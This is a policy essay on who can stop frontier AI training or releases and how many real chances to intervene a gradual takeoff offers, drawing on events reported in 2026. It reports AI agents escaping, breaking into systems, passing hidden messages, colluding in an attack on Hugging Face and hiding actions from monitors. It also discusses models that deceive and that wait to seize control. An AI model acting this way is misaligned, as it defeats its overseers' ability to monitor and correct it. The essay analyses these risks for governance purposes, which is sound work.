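| Shareholders | What the company publishes | No, but they can sell or sue | No | No |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | How much computing a customer buys | Yes, by cutting off service or sales | Yes, in the same way | Only their own customers |
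| US federal authorities | What companies share and investigators demand | Probably some releases | Probably, for the same releases | No clear general power |
| US state authorities | Reports that state law requires | No, but some can fine | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents and its own tests, on demand | Sales in the EU | Sales in the EU | Any developer that sells in the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | What companies agree to share | No | No | No |
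| China's government | Broad access to Chinese companies | Yes, in China | Yes, in China | Chinese developers only |

A board may have less power than it appears to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025. For the European Union, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the most serious risks, according to OpenAI's governance framework. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned five days later. The directors had not accused him of breaking a safety rule, so the episode did not test a safety halt, but it does suggest that a board can't enforce an unpopular decision if most of the staff are ready to leave.

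Suppliers have used their power against other kinds of customer. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division cut off Parler, a social network, which then went offline for about a month. Amazon would find it much harder to cut off Anthropic because it is a large investor in the company, and Microsoft has the same difficulty with OpenAI. A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips but can't ordinarily switch off those it has sold, so a refusal would affect later training runs but not the current one.

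China's regulators can require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and they can order it to suspend the service. They have no such power over American developers, and the US government's only power over Chinese developers is to restrict their supply of chips.

### An alarm without an order

A company can be slow to stop a training run even when it has the power to do so. In September 2026, a monitor flagged a model's behavior during the training run that led to OpenAI's second pause, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run should then have stopped automatically. It didn't, which OpenAI says led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

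The evidence had reached a person within minutes, and somebody had the technical means to end the run, but there seems to have been no rule about what to do when the automatic stop failed. OpenAI's rule for security alarms, which requires a pause if doubt remains after 30 minutes, would have ended the run about two hours sooner.

A default in favor of stopping makes sense because a needless halt is usually much cheaper than a missed escape. Suppose a needless halt wastes $50,000 of computing and a real escape does $5 million of damage if it continues. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real, so an engineer on night duty can be right to stop the system even if they think an escape is unlikely. But the engineer may hesitate, since whoever orders a needless halt has to explain it the next morning. A company that wants quick stops therefore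 has to promise not to punish mistaken ones.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how it works:

1. A researcher registers each job and receives an identifier for it. If a model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
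3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitor has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request.

The job's own program may keep running, but it receives no more output from the model. The system therefore works even if the job doesn't shut down when instructed, which matters when the job contains an agent that is good at getting around restrictions.

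A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can keep using a permission that somebody has just revoked. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. It hardly matters with a single agent, but a thousand agents that each act every five seconds can take 7,000 more actions before the stop reaches them all.

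If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, it blocks every request until it recovers, according to The Insider. This already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If Control Room had been in place in September and the staff had hesitated for just as long, the two and a half hours would still have passed, and the run would have ended 35 seconds after their decision. The more important improvement is that a monitor, itself an AI model, can give the order without waiting for a person. How well that works depends on how often the monitor is wrong, and OpenAI has published neither the number of jobs the monitor has stopped nor the number of false alarms.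 If false alarms are common, researchers will press the company to make the monitor less sensitive.

Control Room doesn't specify who may restart a job. After both of its training pauses in 2026, OpenAI decided for itself whether to resume. It says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays" to its research, so the people making that decision worked for the company that the delays were hurting.

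A company should let any one of many people order a stop but require several to agree to a restart, because a mistaken stop is easy to undo and a mistaken restart may not be. Suppose five people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a danger. The chance of a stop is 97% if any one of them can order it, and 50% if three must agree. For the same reason, one objection out of five should be enough to delay a restart.

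### What embedded evaluators were promised and what they got

None of those five is currently an outsider. The nearest candidates are embedded evaluators, who come from outside organizations but work within a company with access close to an employee's. On September 12, Amodei promised to admit them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic defends the idea by comparing it to banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any observer, so regulators place examiners in its offices to notice dangerous behavior in time. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices or, in the worst case, help close it.

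The companies offered evaluators less independence in negotiations than in public. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

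Ten days later Anthropic reached a fairly strong agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start with less access and independence. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish.

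OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The table compares the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
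| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest RL run | A single run, which is less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only internally |
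| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI against rumor, but it also weakens the evidence that evaluators working on site are best placed to collect.

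In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these terms are good news but fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, the engagements are short, and none of the four checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls auditors haggling over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's commitment, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the stated reason for their dismissal was that they had improperly shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who know about them may say less to the next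 evaluator.

The three outside researchers who investigated the July attack were also short of time, spending six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

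Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, though he would rather have them than not. The scale of Anthropic's records supports his view. Its search for internet access alone flagged 9.2 million records, and six people each reading one a minute, eight hours every working day, would need almost 13 years to get through them. Evaluators will have to read a sample or trust AI to do the reading.

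The published descriptions give none of these evaluators the power to halt a run, delay a release or veto a restart. They can publish their findings, which can have considerable influence, because a bad report from METR could alarm customers or give a regulator grounds to act. But a report takes weeks, and a dangerous training run may need a decision in minutes. A company could easily strengthen its evaluators' influence by promising that after any serious incident it will not resume the affected work until they have published an opinion on the repairs. It could still ignore the opinion, but the public would know it had done so.

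The auditor and board committee in the White House accord don't fill the gap, because the accord doesn't require either of them to stop anything. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* cites critics who compare the use of private auditors to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate instead. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, and Congress later barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

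AI has no such rule yet. METR takes no money from AI companies, which is one reason its findings deserve more trust than most. But Anthropic is also working with Faculty as an evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture have agreed to commit at least $1 billion each to developing new safeguards. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence, and it is hard to see how a subsidiary of so large a partner meets that criterion, however good its work.

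### What governments can stop

The EU has the strongest formal power over a model. The European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

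Like any other hold on release, withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop a company from training its successor in Texas or using the model in its own research. The power is therefore better suited to a model that is dangerous in the hands of users than to one that is dangerous to train. Losing European customers would still be expensive, so a developer that expects a withdrawal has a reason to fix the fault before release.

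The British institute relies on companies' cooperation. In a submission published with OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists the US and UK institutes among the outside groups whose testing adds a check on its main risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes a 2024 arrangement that allowed the American institute to see the company's next model before release. Such access gives governments some of their best evidence, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

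Federal officials in the United States may have gone further in practice, if Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that they have regularly prevented releases. State authorities can do less. California can fine a developer that breaks its reporting rules, but it can't order a training run to stop.

### Pressure from inside

Employees often know about a problem before a board or a regulator does. In November 2026 Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame (2026), staff said the next models outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but have become harder to control in internal tests. Some may never be released. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories and halting the training of even more advanced ones.

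Neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic pointed to its delay of pretraining. Anthropic also said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, as the July attack had already shown. Axios did not name its sources, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But their account fits what the companies had said openly, since OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior.

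Staff can act as well as speak out, but mostly as a group. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses to work on a model, but several hundred employees who threaten to leave can reverse a board decision, as they did at OpenAI in 2023 to bring back the chief executive. As that case suggests, employees' interests don't always favor caution. Many hold shares that a long pause could make less valuable.

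Companies have also made it expensive to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements allowed it to take back stock options it had already granted and required employees to stay silent. Altman announced that the company had removed these clauses. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to provide a way to report risks anonymously and to promise not to retaliate against those who went public. California has since given some protection to employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

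Hiring can also put pressure on companies. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi thinks this usually has good effects but suspects that some candidates name whatever they believe Anthropic wants to hear. This pressure works best for practices that are easy for rivals to adopt. A competitor trying to attract researchers is much more likely to copy a publication policy than a six-month halt.

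Shareholders became more influential in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The clearest benefit so far has been disclosure. Both the delay to pretraining and the finding that Anthropic had met its AI research threshold appeared in filings to investors, who can sue if a company misleads them about something that affects the share price.

The same investors may punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, but that delay was six weeks and two new models were already on sale. Investors could react very differently to a year without a new product. Anthropic has some protection as a public benefit corporation, because its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects alongside profit. Under the arrangement it announced in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also come to choose a majority of the directors, but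 a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Large index funds own shares in most of the leading technology companies, so they lose little if Anthropic slows down and Google gains its customers. They would lose a great deal from a disaster that damaged the whole economy. In theory, then, the biggest shareholders should favor rules that slow every developer together. But index funds seldom press companies on matters like this, and they have shown little sign of starting with AI.

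### Few holders or many

A handful of companies build the most capable models, and in each of them a few people can order a halt. People disagree about whether this is an advantage. Scott Alexander worried that a gradual takeoff would leave no person or group really in control. On that view, having few decision makers is fortunate because they can agree quickly.

An agreement is less likely to hold when more companies have to keep it. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three companies and 53% for six. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists six companies that signed the White House accord: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. If one company breaks the agreement, the others have a reason to do the same.

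But the same few companies have similar incentives. They all want to be first, and those that have sold shares or hope to do so need to convince investors that they will grow. They also copy one another's methods and increasingly rely on the same evaluators. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of overlooking a certain kind of fault. The chance that all three overlook it is one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but could be close to one in ten if they share the same tests and assumptions. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which lets it compare them, but any blind spot in its methods would affect both.

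The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the value of having several authorities that can each stop something on their own. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, on March 10, 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The United States, whose regulator had certified the plane and left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, did not follow until March 13. Each regulator also decided for itself when flights could resume, so Boeing had to satisfy more than one of them before the plane could return everywhere. American airlines were flying it again by the end of 2020, but Chinese airlines only in 2023, a delay that was probably partly political.

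AI has nothing quite like this, because a ban in one country doesn't stop another country from training a model. The comparison still favors an arrangement in which a few developers can coordinate a slowdown, and several bodies with different interests can each order a stop and object to a restart.

The most controversial of these additional bodies is a government regulator with the power to halt training. Officials know less about a model than its developers do, and they could halt a run that a hospital or a defense against cyberattacks depends on. A president could use the power against a company that had criticized him, and the government could demand favors for letting a run continue. Americans for Responsible Innovation has complained that officials already block releases on unspecified criteria, which suggests that this fear is realistic.

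If officials are already stopping releases informally, a law with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would restrain them as well as the companies. The alternative is to leave the decision with developers, and even Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage thezvi quotes. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic could not build AI safely, but thezvi points out that he doesn't explain how he would find this out or why he would then stop. Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm afterwards, which is little help if the harm is large enough.

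Legislators could limit the damage from a mistaken halt order by capping its length. If capability doubles every four months, a 30-day halt sets a developer back about a quarter of a doubling. That matters in a close race, but an open-ended ban would do much more damage. A regulator that wanted more time would have to persuade a court or an expert panel, with the embedded evaluators as witnesses. The regulator's power to halt should add to everyone else's and leave theirs intact. If companies treated the regulator's approval as proof that a model was safe, their own staff might stop looking for faults.

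## How many decision points are real

An order to halt helps only if someone gives it while it can still work. The argument that a gradual takeoff offers many chances to do this has four premises, any of which may be false. Counting new models and alarming results therefore gives only a first estimate of the number of real chances.

### Counting for 2026

The count has four steps:

1. Choose one decision maker, such as a company or a legislature.
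2. List the new models and alarming results of the period by the date they happened.
3. Cross out each one that lacked a signal, an available action, someone able to take it, or enough time.
4. Merge events that a single response dealt with.

The table does this in outline for ten events at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Event in 2026 | Decision point for the company? | Decision point for Congress? |
|---|---|---|
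| January: a Claude model breaks into a real system during a hacking exercise | No signal: Anthropic found out months later | No signal |
| February: OpenAI first rates a model High in cybersecurity | Yes, though much of the work on securing its research systems began only in summer | Too little time: Astra reached the next level about six months later |
| February: Anthropic holds back Mythos | Yes | No suitable bill |
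| Before July: OpenAI's agents leave one another messages for months | No signal: nobody noticed | No signal |
| July: OpenAI discovers the attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, and still open |
| July: Anthropic finds that Claude models had broken into real systems | Yes | Merged with the attack |
| August: OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Merged with the attack, since much the same security work answered both | Merged |
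| September: an agent in training reaches the internet | Yes | Merged |
| September: GPT-6.1 Astra misleads users more often than earlier models | Yes | Merged |
| November: Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met | Yes | Merged |

That leaves seven decision points for the companies, four at OpenAI and three at Anthropic, and neither company could use the other's. Congress has had one, which opened in July and had not produced a law by early December. A count of ten based on the year's news would somewhat overstate the companies' chances to act and overstate Congress's tenfold.

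Some of these entries are debatable. The Astra finding could be a separate entry, because it came from a test and the Hugging Face attack did not. The list also omits other developers and undisclosed events. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. There were probably more than ten events, but nobody could act on the hidden ones when they happened.

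### How often each action fits into two years

Suppose a takeoff lasts two years and a new signal arrives at the start of each quarter, for eight signals in total. A decision maker can use a signal only if the resulting action takes effect before the two years are over. An institution that handles one problem at a time must also finish responding to one signal before it starts on the next. Its number of usable chances is the smaller of the number of signals that arrive early enough to act on and the number of responses it can complete one after another in two years.

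| Action | Time it takes | How many fit end to end | Signals that come early enough | Usable chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a research job | 35 seconds | About 1.8 million | 8 | 8 |
| Pause training | 6 weeks | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Repair widely used software | 6 months | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Pass a law and bring it into force | 18 months | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Negotiate a treaty | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the quickest actions even quicker does not add decision points, because the number of signals already limits how often the company can decide. The legislature is limited by time, and its one chance to act comes in the first six months, when the evidence is weakest, unless it has already passed a law with a trigger.

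Treaties can be quicker than the table suggests. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, after about five years of failing to agree on a wider ban. They did so by leaving out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this case to show why a limit on the speed of AI's self-improvement would be harder to agree on, because a data center training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

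Even spacing is also a generous assumption, because the gaps between signals shrink if AI speeds up AI research. If the first gap is eight months and each later gap is 30% shorter than the one before, seven signals arrive, at roughly months 0, 8, 13.6, 17.5, 20.3, 22.2 and 23.5. Four of the seven fall in the last six and a half months. The legislature can still use only the first, and the software maintainers can use three.

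The count should also stop at the point of no return, which may come well before the takeoff ends. An AI system, or a small group of people with control of one, might gain enough political or military power that nobody could remove them, while the economy still looked fairly ordinary. People might not realize it had happened. If it happened in month 15, there would be five chances for a six-week pause and none for an 18-month law.

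### Ten chances that are worth three

A decision point is also worth less if the same thing that spoiled the last one will spoil it too. Suppose there are *n* chances and people use each with probability *p*. If the chances are independent, the probability that people use at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten chances are independent and people have a 30% probability of using each, the probability that they use at least one is 97%. At the other extreme, one shared cause decides all ten, such as whether the president will veto any AI law. People then use all of them or none, so the probability is 30%, the same as for a single chance.

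The truth probably lies in between. Suppose the world is equally likely to be responsive, so that people use each chance with probability 55%, or unresponsive, so that they use each with probability 5%. The average is still 30%. People almost certainly use at least one of the ten chances in a responsive world, but do so only 40% of the time in an unresponsive one, so the overall probability is 70%. About three and a half independent chances at 30% each would give the same result.

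| How the ten chances are linked | Probability that people use at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent, 30% each | 97% |
| Responsive world (55% each) or unresponsive world (5% each), equally likely | 70% |
| One shared cause decides all ten | 30% |

In the middle case, doubling the number of chances to 20 raises the figure from 70% to 82%. Keeping ten chances but raising the probability in the unresponsive world from 5% to 15% raises it to 90%. Making reluctant institutions slightly quicker to act may therefore do more good than stretching the takeoff over twice as many steps.

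Missed chances are also evidence that the world is unresponsive. If people ignore the first three signals, the probability that the world is unresponsive rises from 50% to about 90%, and the probability that they will act on the fourth falls from 30% to about 10%. People are most tempted to count on another chance after missing several, when they have the least reason to expect that they will use it.

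All of this assumes that using one chance is enough. That may be true of a good law, which keeps working after the vote, but a pause deals with only one model, and the next one has to be dealt with in turn. If a takeoff brings ten separate dangers and developers have a 90% chance of handling each, they have only a 35% chance of handling all ten. To have a 90% chance of handling all ten, they would need about a 99% chance on each.

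Links between the cases now raise the chance of handling all ten dangers. If one shared cause, such as a company's security culture, decides every case, that chance is 90%. Second attempts also raise it. With two independent tries at each danger, each try 90% likely to work, at least one succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of handling all ten is again about 90%.

An intervention with more chances may also need to succeed more often. A law gets one chance in two years but might need to work only once, while a pause gets eight chances but may have to work nearly every time.

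### The same people with the same beliefs

One reason to think the chances are linked is that the same few people decide each time. When Amodei called in September for the industry to pace its progress, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed him within 48 hours, and within 72 hours President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. They seem to have responded from settled views, and most of them will decide again next time.

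The article also describes a model of a two-player race, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Each player's choice depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure the players are that there is a prize at all. Depending on these factors, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader pauses while the other side races to catch up.

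In this model, an incident matters only if it changes one of those four quantities. An official alarmed by a security breach may still believe that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Trump has put it, and would then make the same decision after the tenth breach as after the first. The model's most useful finding for planners is that when the leader pauses and the laggard sprints, the situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply is cut.

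But beliefs did change in 2026. The revised FRONTIER Act dropped its restrictions on stronger state laws within months, and voters gave both houses of Congress to the other party. A two-year takeoff would include at least one congressional election, so legislators are more likely to change than company heads, whom almost nobody can replace. The evidence fits the mixed case better than one where a single cause decides everything, though a very responsive world would not have gone five months without a law.

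### Control that gets harder with time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is expensive and slow. The evidence dilemma concerns how much people know when they act, and Collingridge's dilemma adds that their power to act shrinks as their knowledge grows.

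Leaded gasoline shows how much one early decision can matter. American companies began selling it in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and in 1925 the manufacturer stopped sales while a committee appointed by the surgeon general investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Carmakers and refiners then designed engines and fuels around the additive. The government began to phase it out only in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. In 1925 there was a clear warning, sales had stopped and somebody could have acted, but the next good opportunity came almost half a century later.

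Growth in the number of developers could similarly close off options for controlling AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside attempt in 2023 to state OpenAI's reasoning as strongly as possible, gives this as a reason to start the takeoff early. The leading laboratories are now few, mostly Western and fairly cautious, and their need for computing power makes them easy to find. Later they may be more numerous and harder to coordinate.

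The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that AI is a "normal technology" comparable to electricity. They doubt that AI will become uncontrollable, but they think that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and that falling costs will make restrictions ever harder to enforce. Restricting developers will probably get harder, since even people who disagree this much about the danger agree that it will.

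Economic dependence is the other way options can close. A hospital or bank that has rebuilt its work around a model will resist losing it, and so will its customers. The evidence for 2026 is more reassuring here. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes mainstream businesses as slow to adopt AI, citing a bank whose chatbot still cannot sort out a failed transfer. But companies that have spent so much on computing need revenue soon, and Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside non-technology companies to speed up adoption.

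Dependence also closes some options much sooner than others. Withdrawing a model that people already use is much harder than delaying one that nobody has used yet. Anthropic could postpone its next pretraining run partly because customers still had everything they had paid for. A planner who expects dependence to grow should therefore worry first about decisions to withdraw a model.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He advised people to prefer decisions that they could later correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. For AI, that could mean that a bank keeps a second supplier and a way to do essential work by hand, and that a developer keeps older models ready for use. Narayanan and Kapoor offer similar advice for the pacing problem, the inability of ordinary regulation to keep up with technology. They would have governments build resilience, the capacity to limit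 harm when something goes wrong, rather than try to identify every risk beforehand. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses against cyberattacks, which would be useful even if AI never became uncontrollable.

### Failures that weaker systems don't show

An AI system that wanted to seize control would need to be able to do so, to hide its intention, and to judge whether an attempt would succeed. All three abilities could grow smoothly. But if the system became good at hiding and judging before it became good at seizing control, it would have no reason to try early, and people would see no failed attempts before the one that worked. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain gets no warning even though discontent has grown gradually.

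People who expect warnings reply that deception should show up in smaller matters first. An AI that misleads its developers about its deepest aims will probably also mislead them about whether it finished a task, and some of those lies will be clumsy. OpenAI saw something like this in GPT-6.1 Astra, which more often hid or misrepresented what it had done.

The breaches of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether warnings come early. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the breaches support continuity, because everyone learned about the "rogue" agents while they were still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm.

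That is true of the agents that people caught. But OpenAI's agents had left one another messages for months before anyone noticed, and investigators are more likely to find the careless cases. The year therefore gives good evidence that reckless behavior appears early and in mild forms, but almost none about an AI that would wait. If such an AI existed, more models would not give developers more decision points, and they would need another source of signals, such as methods for reading what happens inside a model.

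### Systems that fail together

A related argument is that most of the world's AI agents could end up as copies or close relatives of a few models, because training a leading model is expensive and copying one is cheap. If the original has a hidden fault, its copies have it too, and its successor may inherit it if the old model helps build the new one or developers reuse the same training process. Copies with the same hidden aim might also cooperate and wait for the same opportunity, so that sound systems never get a chance to expose them. On this view, most of what follows depends on whether the first very capable model is sound, and later decision points add little even in a slow takeoff.

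The reply is that similar methods do not have to produce similar faults. Companies adapt the same base model to different tasks with different data, which may change what it tries to do. Humans are built much alike, yet they quarrel and inform on one another. Developers who find and correct faults will also make later systems differ from earlier ones, unless the faults are well hidden from the start.

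Events at OpenAI give both sides some support, because they show that systems from one company can share a fault and cooperate without all doing the same thing. GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin habit of its predecessors. The New Indian Express reports that, according to METR's investigation, agents in the attack on Hugging Face gave up copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. Yet thousands of agents escaped and only hundreds joined the attack.

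Shared faults most undermine the remedy of returning to an earlier version. If the earlier version has the same fault, a company that withdraws a model has nothing sound to put in its place. An event that looked like a decision point then isn't one, because no action is available. Customers can face the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when many products depend on one model, a single weakness exposes them all, comparing this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They therefore prefer many competing models to a few tightly controlled ones. Having many models would make common failures less likely but shared pauses harder to arrange.

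### Whether practice makes the next decision better

Practice can improve many decisions at once, just as shared causes can spoil them. People who argue for many chances count on this. In the reconstruction of OpenAI's case, each deployment is one of humanity's several "shots", and people adapt a little after each. OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some support, since the company missed its agents' earlier messages for months but then noticed September's escape within minutes.

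Practice helps most if the early failures are survivable. Suppose there are ten dangers, and with practice the probability of handling each rises steadily from 80% for the first to 98% for the last. If failing at any of them is fatal, the probability of surviving all ten is 31%, no better than with a constant 89%. If people can survive failing at the first five, only the last five matter, and the probability is 73%, compared with 56% at a constant 89%. In a gradual takeoff the early dangers should be the milder ones, which is a better argument for gradual progress than the number of chances it gives.

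Practice is limited to the failures people have seen. OpenAI became much better at noticing and stopping agents that escape, but that does little to prepare it for a model that cheats on its tests or for a biological weapon. The skill also fades if the staff who gained it leave.

The pauses of 2026 are the strongest direct evidence that people use their chances to act. Of the seven decision points in the count for companies, only OpenAI's first High rating was largely wasted. That is close to what one would expect if people responded to warnings, but the count probably omits alarms that a company saw and ignored. The companies also gave up fairly little, since the training pauses lasted weeks and they kept selling their other models. These decisions therefore do not show how often a company would accept a year's delay.

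The case for many chances also includes the claim that the leading developers will coordinate once a test shows that a system is dangerous. The Astra finding came from such a test, and it led OpenAI to slow its own work. Amodei called for coordination five weeks later and quickly won support, but by early December the developers had not agreed on a common limit. A commenter on the reconstruction also objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have some influence over the pace, as their pauses show, but they can change it by much only if they act together.

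### Whether slow adoption leaves more time

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most optimistic account of how many chances to act there will be. They separate the invention of an AI method from the making of a product, the decision to use it, and its spread through society, and they expect each stage to have its own speed limit. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

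Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators careful. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road testing could go only a little further than the last. Several levels of government oversaw them, and Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo after losing its license.

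On this account, most of the risk comes from using AI, so many thousands of hospitals, banks, employers and regulators make the decisions that matter. An AI that interprets its instructions absurdly would fail in some minor job long before anyone gave it an important one. There would be far more than ten chances to intervene, and they would be much closer to independent because so many separate decision makers would be involved.

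There is good evidence for the essay's claim that hospitals change slowly, and Mint's account of slow adoption in 2026 is consistent with it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about hospitals.

The events of 2026 did more to weaken another part of the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan now acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still expect companies to be able to control their agents if the companies invest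 enough in it.

Their original count therefore holds for some dangers but not others. A faulty medical tool or a biased hiring program has to get past many separate decisions before it does widespread harm, but a model that breaks out of a test has to get past only a few people at one company, and slow adoption elsewhere gives those people no extra time.

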